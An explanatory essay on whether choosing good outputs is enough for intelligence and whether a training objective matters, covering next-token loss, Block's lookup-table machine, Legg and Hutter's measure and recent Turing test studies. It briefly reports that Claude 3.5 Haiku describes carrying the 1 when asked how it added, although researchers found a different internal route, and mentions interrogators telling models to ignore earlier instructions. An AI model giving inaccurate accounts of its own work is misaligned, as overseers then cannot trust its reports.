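# Is choosing outputs well enough for intelligence, and does the training objective matter?

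## What the two questions ask

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its makers first train it to predict how text continues, and then to give answers that people find useful. Such systems now write software, solve mathematics problems and hold long conversations, but people disagree about whether this is intelligence. Some hold that a system that reliably picks good outputs for its inputs is intelligent, whatever its training objective. Others reply that an unintelligent process can produce good outputs, or that a system trained to predict text only ever predicts text.

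Critics often give the two replies together, but someone could accept either one and reject the other. The reply about mindless processes concerns how a system works now, while "they only trained it to predict text" concerns how the system came to be what it is. Distinguishing the replies requires three notions, and adding two-digit numbers is a simple enough task to illustrate all three.

### Four ways to add

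There are 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, such as 37+48. Each of these four devices could print 85 when someone types in that sum.

| Device | How it gets from 37+48 to 85 | What training adjusted it to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Stored table | Finds the entry for 37+48 among 10,000 stored sums | Nothing: a programmer filled it in |
| Carrying program | Adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, adds 3, 4 and 1 to get 8 | Nothing: a programmer wrote it |
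| Predicting network | By whatever steps training produced | The probability it gives to the text that really followed "37+48=" |
| Rewarded network | By whatever steps training produced | Its rate of correct sums |

If all four systems get every sum right, they share an *input-output function* on these inputs. This function pairs each possible input with the output a system gives, regardless of how the system produces it. The middle column describes each system's *mechanism*, the internal steps from input to output. The last column gives its *training objective*, the score that training adjusts the system to improve.

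A claim that two systems have the same function is always about some range of inputs. The stored table and the carrying program have the same function on these inputs, but the table has no entry for 137+48, which the program can add without any change.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the difference between a table and an algorithm to reuse. A table stores each output separately, while an algorithm stores one rule and applies it to every input. If each number gets one more digit, the table grows a hundredfold, to a million entries, but the rule doesn't change.

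Two rules can also differ while giving the same answers. In *The mind as the software of the brain*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) describes two multipliers that accept and print only decimal numbers. One converts the numbers to binary, multiplies them, and converts the result back, while the other works in decimal throughout. Block counts them as different computing devices despite their identical functions. He makes an exception at the bottom level, where processes are not broken into simpler ones. The components there include logic gates, which turn two signals into one. For a gate, only the function counts, whether it runs on electricity or water pressure.

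The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* describes a similar division that the vision scientist David Marr made in 1982, using a cash register as his example. Marr separated what the register computes (addition) from its algorithm (adding the least significant digits first and carrying) and its implementation (wires and transistors). "Mechanism" here mostly means Marr's algorithm. A training objective belongs to none of his three levels, because it concerns how a device came about.

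### Next-token prediction, step by step

The predicting network needs more explanation because "predicting the next token" refers to two procedures, one for training a model and one for generating text with it.

A *token* is the unit of text a model works on: a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Short numbers are often single tokens. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three text-predicting models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B). In all three, any number from 0 to 361 is one token, so the answer "85" is a single prediction.

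The next token in the training text serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, explains that a run of five tokens yields four exercises, in which the model predicts the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. A mask keeps the model from using later tokens. In each exercise the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "37+48=" it might give 0.5 to "85", 0.2 to "75", and spread the rest over thousands of others.

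The score for each exercise is the *loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Over a text with N predicted tokens, training uses the average:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

If the text has "85" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.693 to the sum. A probability of 0.01 adds 4.605, and a probability of 1 adds nothing. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each of the model's *weights* (its internal numbers) would change the loss. The training program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process on more text.

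This formula has no term for correct arithmetic or truth. Suppose that nine texts in ten have 85 after "37+48=" and the tenth has the mistake 75. The lowest average loss, about 0.33, comes from giving 85 a probability of 0.9 and 75 a probability of 0.1. A model that gave 85 a probability of 0.99 and 75 a probability of 0.01 would have a higher loss, about 0.47. A reward for correct sums would instead push the probability of 75 towards zero, so the two objectives in the table favour different probabilities exactly where the training text is wrong.

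To generate text, a user supplies a beginning. The model computes probabilities for the next token, a separate rule picks one, and the program appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. At this stage there is no correct continuation to compare the output with, and the weights stay fixed. The picking rule affects the function. If it always takes the most probable token, the model that assigns 0.9 to 85 and 0.1 to 75 prints 85 every time, just as the stored table does. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, about one answer in ten is 75. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers often allow some randomness because always taking the most probable token can make prose repetitive.

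The flawless predictor in the example is an idealisation, but real predictors come near to matching the stored table. On the 10,000 sums, Kantamneni and Tegmark measured 80.5% correct for GPT-J, 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B and 98.0% for Llama3.1-8B. All three are small models by current standards, and even the best got about 200 sums wrong.

### What post-training adds

A *base model*, which is trained only to predict the next token, continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions. In an example from CSET, a user wants a short program. A base model may well write it if the prompt reads like the start of a document that contains such a program, but will probably give nothing useful if the prompt is a polite request.

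*Post-training* is the training after this first round. Part of it uses examples of good answers. The loss for this part can be the same as before, except that a developer may count only the tokens of the answer, as Raschka notes. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The rewarded network in the table is a toy case of reinforcement learning.

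According to *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 were trained only to predict text. Current assistants have all had further training. Saying that they were trained to predict text is therefore true but incomplete, and anyone who argues from the training objective has to specify which part of the training they mean.

### Intelligence, and the two questions about it

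The relevant sense of "intelligence" comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which uses the word for "something like the possession of thought or reason". A child who adds slowly and makes mistakes has intelligence in this sense, but most people would say that a pocket calculator does not, however fast it is. Block sets aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another, so ranking a system above or below a person on a test is a different exercise.

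Intelligence in this sense is also distinct from consciousness, which Block calls a "mongrel" concept in *Concepts of Consciousness* because the word covers several different things. Most often, people use it to mean that there is something it is like to be the system. Block separates this from intelligence when he discusses John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a program by hand to produce sensible Chinese replies. He is inclined to think that the person is running a second, intelligent, Chinese-speaking system, but he doubts that this system would be conscious. Searle would be less willing to separate the two, because he holds that only a conscious system can have states that are about something.

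The first question is whether the capacity to give good outputs over a wide enough range of inputs is enough to make a system intelligent. *Behavioural sufficiency* is the thesis that it is. Block rejects this thesis in favour of what he named *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing behind it. His main example is an imagined machine that converses by finding stored replies. The second question is whether it matters how a system came to perform as it does, and in particular whether having been trained to predict text counts against its being intelligent.

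Someone can deny that behaviour is sufficient for intelligence without taking a view on whether history matters. If they think the stored table lacks something the carrying program has, their objection is about mechanism. They can still hold that a carrying rule is just as good whether training produced it or a programmer wrote it, or they can hold that its origin matters too. Likewise, someone who thinks origins are irrelevant may or may not think a table is as good as a rule.

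The two questions have one real link. If the right capacity for outputs is enough for intelligence, no fact about training can make a system that has it unintelligent. But even someone who firmly believes the capacity is enough can care about training, because training determines whether a system gets the capacity, and because no tester can check every input.

### Three ways an objective could matter

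A training objective could matter as a cause of what a system learns. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) argues that the pressure to predict a sequence of tokens accurately can organise activity inside a language model into something that functions like a computing procedure. The objective alone does not ensure this, because a network of any real size could instead store the answers to 10,000 sums. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) removed that option by training small networks on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, with the same kind of loss as above. Five-digit addition alone has 10 billion possible questions, the networks had about 10 million weights, and every training step used fresh sums.

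Most of these networks got fewer than ten sums in a million wrong, and the researchers found the same carrying scheme in every accurate one that could add. Working from left to right, the network identifies whether each column's two digits will produce a carry (6+7), won't (2+3), or might (5+4, which carries only if the column to its right does). It then resolves the uncertain columns. Different networks used different components for these jobs. The researchers had also added many long chains of carries to the training data after early networks failed on them, so the results were due as much to the data as to the loss.

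A training objective could also matter as **evidence** about the mechanism for an observer who has not looked inside the model, but it is a poor guide. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and together they yield 95. Someone who knew only that the model learned from text would naturally guess that it had memorised a big table of sums or picked up the school method, but the researchers found neither. When a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the 1. Anthropic concedes that its research method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

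Kantamneni and Tegmark propose another mechanism for the three models they studied. They think the models represent each number as a point on a helix, a coil that encodes both the number's size and its last digits, and add by a process similar to turning a clock hand. They note that other researchers find only a collection of rules of thumb in such models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites tests in which models that were good at ordinary addition did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. This looks more like matching surface patterns than grasping the rule. All these models were at some stage trained to predict the next token, yet accounts of how they add differ widely. When researchers can inspect a mechanism directly, they no longer need the training objective as a clue to it.

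The strongest claim is that the objective is part of what makes something intelligent. If the predicting network and the rewarded network ended up with exactly the same weights, they would have the same mechanism and compute the same function. Anyone who still said that one adds and the other merely predicts text would be claiming that training history itself matters.

Block thinks intelligence depends on what a system has the capacity to do, not on its history. He imagines swamp particles that come together by chance into an exact duplicate of someone's brain, and he calls the duplicate arguably intelligent although it has no history. But he thinks it has no thoughts *about* anything. It cannot think about the Pantheon, for example, because no information from the Pantheon ever reached it. On this view, a system's history affects what its words are about but does not settle whether it can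 reason. A language model has a stronger claim than the swamp brain to be talking about the Pantheon, because people who had seen the building wrote some of the text that shaped the model.

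## Intelligence defined by what a system can do

Someone who thinks good outputs are enough for intelligence might say that a system is intelligent if it intelligently chooses its output given its input. This sentence has two readings, one of which hardly anyone would dispute.

In the *process sense*, a system chooses intelligently when it uses intelligence to choose, as when a chess player works out her opponent's likely replies before moving. The claim that choosing intelligently is enough for intelligence is then close to a tautology, since anything that uses intelligence has some. Block could accept it without giving up psychologism. It also doesn't help anyone decide whether a language model is intelligent, because they would first have to know whether the model uses intelligence to choose its outputs.

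In the *product sense*, a system chooses intelligently when its output is a good one for the input, whatever steps led to it. The stored table of sums chooses intelligently in this sense when it prints 85 for 37+48. Read this way, the sentence asserts behavioural sufficiency, which is a substantive claim. An argument fails if readers accept the sentence in the process sense but the conclusion depends on the product sense.

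Even supporters of the claim don't think one good output is enough. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player wins the note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but the player doesn't know that this time the questioner will shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the one most likely to succeed given what the player knew. So a "good" output has to mean one that could be expected to succeed, and the claim has to cover how a system performs across many inputs, including ones nobody tries.

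### From Turing's game to Block's capacity

Most versions of the claim descend from the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the original game, a judge questions a man and a woman, and Turing asked whether a computer could satisfactorily play the man's part. In the current version, the judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to say which is which. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) explains that Turing offered the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Rapaport takes the game to describe how people come to judge that something is intelligent, rather than what intelligence is. Block notes that Turing was willing to settle for a sufficient condition, so a machine that fails the test might still think.

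Other people turned the test into a definition. The *operational* version defines being intelligent as passing the test if someone administers it. Block objects that this makes a measuring instrument infallible by definition. A machine that passed by a fluke would have to count as intelligent, and a thinking machine that failed because of a loose cable would not.

Replacing "passes" with "is disposed to pass" fixes this. A disposition is a tendency that something can have without ever showing it, as a glass can be brittle and never break. A single pass or failure is then only evidence about the tendency, and it can mislead.

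But the judge is still part of the definition, and judges make mistakes in both directions. A good judge might recognise an intelligent machine by its machine-like style and mark it down, while a gullible one might accept a mindless program. Block's example of such a program is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA looks for keywords in a ranked list. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so if someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", the program prints one of its stock replies about fathers. When it finds no keyword, it may return to an earlier remark about "my boyfriend" or use a reply from a list of last resorts. Block describes a version of about two hundred lines of code. Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Block thinks it would be silly if how easily people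 are fooled determined whether a machine thinks.

Asking the judge a different question, such as whether each player is as intelligent as an average person, doesn't help. The definition would then use the word it is supposed to define, and a prejudiced judge would still be prejudiced.

Block therefore removes the judge from the definition. He assumes for the sake of argument that a "sensible" reply can be defined without relying on the notion of intelligence, though he doubts it can. Intelligence, or strictly conversational intelligence, is then the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs. "Any" includes whatever the questioner might have typed as well as what they did type, so the definition doesn't depend on clever questioning.

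This version still excludes some people who can think. A completely paralysed person isn't disposed to reply to anything, and someone who believes it is safer to seem stupid is disposed to reply badly. Philosophers had already used cases like these against behaviourist accounts of other mental states. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and perfect actors who only pretend to be in pain. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what someone does depends on several mental states at once, so a person who wants an ice cream won't take one if they think it is a cone of axle grease.

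Block noticed that these objections only half apply to intelligence. An intelligent person can act stupid, so no disposition to behave in a certain way is *necessary* for intelligence. But the objections leave open that such a disposition could still be *sufficient*. Someone can fake a headache without having one, but it is much harder to imagine an unintelligent system faking intelligence perfectly, for any question at all, because even a strong wish to seem clever doesn't enable anyone to answer questions that are beyond them.

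His last change is to replace the disposition with a *capacity*, and he describes the difference with two kinds of conditional:

- **Disposition:** if the system receives input *i*, it gives output *o*.
- **Capacity:** if the system is in internal state *s* and receives input *i*, it gives output *o*.

For a person, state *s* includes a working mouth or hands and some wish to answer sensibly. For a machine, it might only include intact fuses. The paralysed thinker and the actor who plays dumb both have the capacity, although neither uses it. A behaviourist can mention these internal states without conceding to psychologism, by describing them in physical terms rather than as beliefs or wishes.

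The strongest version of the claim is therefore that a system is conversationally intelligent if it has the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of verbal inputs. Block made the claim this strong to attack it. His counterexample is the lookup-table machine, which has this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Block's definition covers only conversation, and a system either satisfies it or doesn't. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to a fly, a chess computer or a person. They condensed informal definitions by psychologists and other experts into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

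They express this mathematically with an *agent* and an *environment* that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will show. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, always guessing one head is right half the time, while always guessing two is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a better agent will keep count of the results and change its guess.

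An agent's score combines its results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- **π** is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- **μ** is an environment. It gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
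- **E** is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the expected total reward that the agent collects in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- **Υ(π)** (capital upsilon) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

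The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit needed to describe the environment μ. An environment that takes 2 bits to describe has weight 1/4, and one that takes 5 bits has weight 1/32.

| | Reward in the 2-bit environment | Reward in the 5-bit environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.03125 = 0.228 |
| Second agent | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.25 + 1.0 × 0.03125 = 0.156 |

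The first agent scores higher because the simpler environment counts eight times as much as the harder one. Its lead there outweighs the second agent's perfect result in the harder environment. A plain average of the rewards would put the second agent ahead, 0.75 to 0.5.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle that when several hypotheses fit the data, the simplest is preferable. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would earn no marks. Giving simpler environments more weight rewards agents, on average, for expecting simple patterns.

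*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decision-making performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the reference computer. Legg and Hutter reply that switching to another computer adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable choice. But a few bits can reverse the result in the toy case. If another computer needed 5 bits for the first environment and 2 for the second, the second agent would score 0.266 and the first 0.053.

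The measure gives some plausible rankings. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that keeps statistics on which action has earned the most reward after each observation and picks that action nine times in ten. But nobody can calculate exact scores, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning a program can at best approach the true value. They add that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

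The formula represents an agent only by π, its probabilistic input-output function, so two agents with the same π get the same score however they work. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and accept that even an absurdly large table of stored answers would be intelligent if it scored well. The formula doesn't measure speed either. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks it natural to read Turing as holding that intelligence consists in behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances, and he would presumably include speed in "well suited".

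The measure is weaker than Block's version in one respect, because it scores what an agent does and not what it could do. It therefore assigns little intelligence to both the paralysed thinker and the actor who plays dumb. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without pursuing any goal, but they say that such intelligence would be unobservable and would make no practical difference. The low scores are a problem if a high score is supposed to be necessary for intelligence, but not if it only has to be sufficient. The measure also ranks agents without setting a score that counts as thought or reason, so anyone who uses it to argue that a particular system is intelligent has to supply a threshold.

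### The case that language models already qualify

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment arguing that current language models are generally intelligent. Its authors, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist at the University of California San Diego. They start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes them at length, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

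1. People have general intelligence.
2. People attribute it to one another on the basis of behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
3. Artificial systems deserve the same standard.
4. Current language models do at least as well as the people whom everyone credits with general intelligence.
5. So current language models have general intelligence too.

Philosophers call the step from behaviour to intelligence an *inference to the best explanation*. If someone talks sensibly about many subjects and solves unfamiliar problems, intelligence explains the performance better than recitation from a script, though a script is possible in principle. Chen and colleagues think that evidence accumulates, with no single test deciding the matter. They also think people can recognise clear cases without an exact boundary, such as humans, who have general intelligence,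 and pocket calculators, which don't.

Chen and colleagues ask for breadth and depth. According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in each. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels: basic literacy and adequate conversation; expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an olympiad or solving PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They claim that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and they point out that nobody demands the third from a person.

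They use the same comparison to argue against several proposed requirements. General intelligence can't require perfection, because no human is perfect. They also argue that it doesn't require a body. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They say general intelligence doesn't require independent goals either, because an oracle that answered every question accurately would be intelligent even if it only spoke when asked.

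Some philosophers objected to parts of this in comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story observed that the definition is about what humans can do, and that some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, so the radio alien might be intelligent and still not meet the definition. Will Conner thought the comment switched between "intelligence" and "general intelligence", and that it needed more argument against the view that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations. These objections concern how much a system has to be able to do, and they leave open the possibility that a system with more abilities would qualify on its behaviour alone.

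### What the Turing test results add

The best-known evidence in the comment is that in March 2025 people took the model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of Turing tests. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the full study, appeared in May 2026. It reported the design and added a longer version.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays participants in online studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human "witness". The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a human and an AI system at the same time. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the human, so random guessing would pick the AI as the human half the time. They analysed 1,023 games.

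Some systems received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, and background information such as recent news. Others also received a *persona prompt*, which told the model to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human.

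| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Half of the five-minute games had no more than eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran a version with 205 new participants in which all 396 games lasted 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages. They tested LLaMa-3.1-405B again and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with the newer GPT-5. Across their studies, three AI systems reached a pass rate of at least 50%. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models also passed in the 15-minute conversations. This strengthens the case, since tricks like ELIZA's should become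 less convincing as a conversation goes on.

The results are strong evidence that these models can hold a convincing casual conversation, but weaker evidence that they are intelligent. GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA, yet interrogators picked it as the human no more often. Even GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The gap between the top and bottom of the table therefore isn't mainly due to the ability to reply sensibly. A model can lose because it is too polite or knows too much, which is Block's worry about judges who recognise a machine by its style. Bergen himself says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", and that the models won by making mistakes as a person would.

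The gap between 73% and 36% for GPT-4.5 also illustrates Block's distinction between a capacity and a disposition. The model could pass as human all along, but it tended to do so only when someone described the character it should play.

Most of these games were closer to friendly conversation than to aggressive probing, a distinction Rapaport borrows from Daniel Dennett. In 61% of them the interrogator made small talk, and only 12% included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate interrogators typed something strange or tried a known trick, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Jones and Bergen can't tell whether those methods worked or whether better interrogators happened to choose them. Block's version of the claim requires sensible replies to *any* input, and the games tested a small and mostly easy part of that range.

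The expert-level evidence avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on seeming human. The website Briefly reprints part of Chen and colleagues' list, which includes gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems that models helped leading mathematicians prove, and scientific hypotheses that later held up in experiments. This evidence supports the fourth premise much better than the 73% figure does, but it shows depth in particular fields, and the premise also requires breadth.

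### Evidence of intelligence or a definition of it

The comment's main argument needs only the claim that good performance is strong *evidence* of intelligence. Someone can accept this and still think that a system could have one without the other. The comment can sound as if it defends the stronger claim that behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, particularly because its opening definition mentions only what a system can do.

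Block agrees that people normally judge whether a system is intelligent by its input-output capacities, and adds only that these can mislead. The lookup-table machine is a counterexample to defining intelligence by those capacities, because a definition has to hold in every possible case. It doesn't refute the claim that they are evidence of intelligence, just as a perfect wax apple doesn't show that looking is a bad way to find apples in an ordinary shop.

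Turing also compared a version of his game to an oral examination, in which examiners try to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The examiners use the answers as evidence of what the student understands. A student who has memorised the standard answers may do well until an examiner asks a follow-up question.

The evidential version creates a difficulty for Chen and colleagues, because other evidence can outweigh the evidence from behaviour. People call one another intelligent without looking inside one another's heads, but what they would find there could still matter. If a surgeon found that a brilliant conversationalist had a radio receiver in place of a brain, his friends would reconsider whether he was intelligent. Researchers can partly look inside a language model, and they know a good deal about its training. The philosopher Tim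 Maudlin objects on these grounds that the same behaviour can support an inference to intelligence for a person but not for a computer. To answer him, a defender of the evidential claim has to show that intelligence remains the best explanation of the behaviour once this other information is included.

Legg and Hutter do not treat the score as evidence of anything further, so they do not have this burden. They say that whether a system understands what it is doing does not matter in practice if its performance is the same either way, and that it isn't clear how to define "understanding" if it has no measurable effects.

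## The lookup table that answers like a person

Legg and Hutter would call an enormous table of stored answers intelligent if it scored well. Block describes such a table that can hold a conversation, and he thinks it obviously has no intelligence. Philosophers often call this machine "Blockhead". McDermott (2013) writes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the computer scientist John McCarthy mentioned the idea in 1956 and that Block later gave the first thorough analysis.

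### Building the machine

Block starts with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words and typing speed is limited, so there are finitely many such strings. Most are gibberish, but some read as conversations in which a judge and the machine take turns, one sentence each. Block keeps the strings in which each of the machine's sentences is a sensible thing to say at that point, however odd the judge's sentences are. What counts as sensible depends on the conversation, so if the judge types "Let's see you talk nonsense", nonsense is a sensible reply.

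A large and clever team of programmers chooses these strings, using their imagination and judgement. Block expects they would have to imitate a particular person to be convincing. He suggests his Aunt Bertha, answering silly questions at a teletype because her nephew asked her to.

The machine does very little. Suppose the judge types "Do you garden?" The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with this sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, perhaps "Only in spring." If the judge then types "Why only then?", the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It repeats this process until the hour is up.

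Because the machine matches the whole conversation so far, it can seem to remember things. McDermott imagines a judge who gives his name as Pradeep and asks for it later. The programmers have stored conversations in which the later reply is "Pradeep", and others for Fred, Michio and every other name the judge might give. McDermott adds that each reply needs its own timing. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if both answers came equally fast.

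In another version, Block replaces the list with a tree. The programmers write one sensible reply to each sentence the judge might open with. Below each reply, they list everything the judge could type next and write one reply to each, continuing this way to the end of the hour. The machine just follows the branch that matches what the judge types.

The tree gives the same replies with less storage. Suppose the judge could choose from only three remarks at each turn, and each conversation had two exchanges. A list covering all nine possible conversations would hold 18 replies, two for each conversation. The tree would hold 12, three for the first exchange and nine for the second.

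### The argument

Block's argument against behavioural sufficiency has two premises:

1. The lookup-table machine has the capacity to give a sensible reply to any sequence of verbal inputs.
2. The lookup-table machine has no intelligence.
3. So the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of verbal inputs is not sufficient for intelligence.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Nobody could build the machine, but Block only needs it to be possible in principle, because he is arguing against a definition.

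Block also argues for psychologism, which in its full form says that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet only one of them be intelligent, because they process information differently. His argument doesn't quite establish this, because the programmers choose sensible replies, which aren't guaranteed to be the replies any real person would give. Block admits this and suggests that the programmers could work out exactly what Aunt Bertha would say from a psychological or physiological theory of her.

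### Whether the machine has the capacity

A judge might try to expose the machine with something its programmers never thought of, such as a new scientific theory. Block, commenting online as NedBlock (2010), explained why this wouldn't work. The programmers write a reply to every sequence of letters and spaces that the judge could type in the remaining time. One of those sequences describes a laser, and another describes a similar device that would break the laws of physics. The programmers only have to respond to each description as an intelligent person would, without inventing either device.

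The machine would contain no information about events after the programmers finished, but Block points out that someone can be intelligent without following the news. The programmers could make the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years.

The time limit is harder to dismiss. The programmers have to know in advance how long the test will last, and when the stored conversations run out, the machine has nothing more to print. Block replies that people have limits too. Few could get through a ninety-year test, and nobody could get through a five-hundred-year one.

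But a person with unlimited life and memory could presumably go on answering new questions using the same abilities, while the machine would need more stored conversations. Block accepts this difference, but he doesn't think a behaviourist can use it. To say what someone would do with unlimited memory, the behaviourist has to separate memory from the mechanisms that handle language and from the motivation to keep answering. The definition of intelligence would then refer to mental mechanisms, which behaviourists wanted to avoid.

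He also describes a machine with no fixed limit on conversation length, whose programmers keep adding to the stored conversations during the test but never see what the judge types. Without this version of the machine, the first premise is true only for conversations up to some length chosen in advance. Even this limited premise is enough to refute the claim that passing a Turing test of a fixed length, however long, guarantees intelligence.

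### Whose intelligence the replies show

Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whatever intelligence appears in its replies belongs to its programmers. If it prints a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it in.

A two-way radio also transmits someone else's intelligence. With a clever person at the other end, it gives sensible replies to whatever anyone says into it. But that person has to hear each question before answering, so the radio itself has no capacity to reply and isn't a counterexample to the definition. The lookup-table machine is a counterexample because it does have this capacity. Its programmers finished their work before the judge began, and no signal from the judge reaches them.

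One might object that this would make every machine unintelligent, since people design all of them. Block answers that his argument doesn't assume designed machines are unintelligent. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, it would work out its own replies, and the intelligence would be its own. He compares this to a child, whose intelligence is the child's own even if skilful parents did a lot to produce it. The programmers of the lookup-table machine gave it finished replies, with no method for producing new ones.

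Block also tells a story about chess, which one of his commentators assured him was true. A man called Jones uses a trick from a comic book to play two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's move onto the other board, then plays the second grandmaster's response against the first. Each grandmaster faces excellent chess, but Jones is only passing moves between them.

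The story illustrates well how performance can mislead, but it doesn't establish the second premise. Jones can obviously think, so he is intelligent in the sense Block cares about. The story shows only that his moves are no evidence of his intelligence. Similarly, if the machine's replies merely echo its programmers, they are no evidence that the machine is intelligent, but it could still be intelligent.

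In a footnote, Block gives his real reason for calling the machine unintelligent, which is that its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". He says this would be equally true if the table had come about by accident. So the second premise depends more on how simple the machine's processing is than on who wrote the replies.

### The charge of redefining intelligence

Block argues that he doesn't change the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what goes on inside. He draws on Hilary Putnam's point about words for natural kinds, such as "gold". Fool's gold can look like gold but isn't gold, because it is a different substance. A chemist who points this out hasn't changed the meaning of the word. Block thinks something can likewise pass all the usual tests for intelligence and turn out not to be intelligent.

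This reply works only if "intelligence" is like "gold". Other words, such as "clock", apply to anything that does a certain job. A sundial and a quartz watch are both clocks, although they have almost nothing in common inside. Someone who thinks "intelligence" is more like "clock" will not accept that the machine is only an imitation, and the comparison with gold gives them no reason to.

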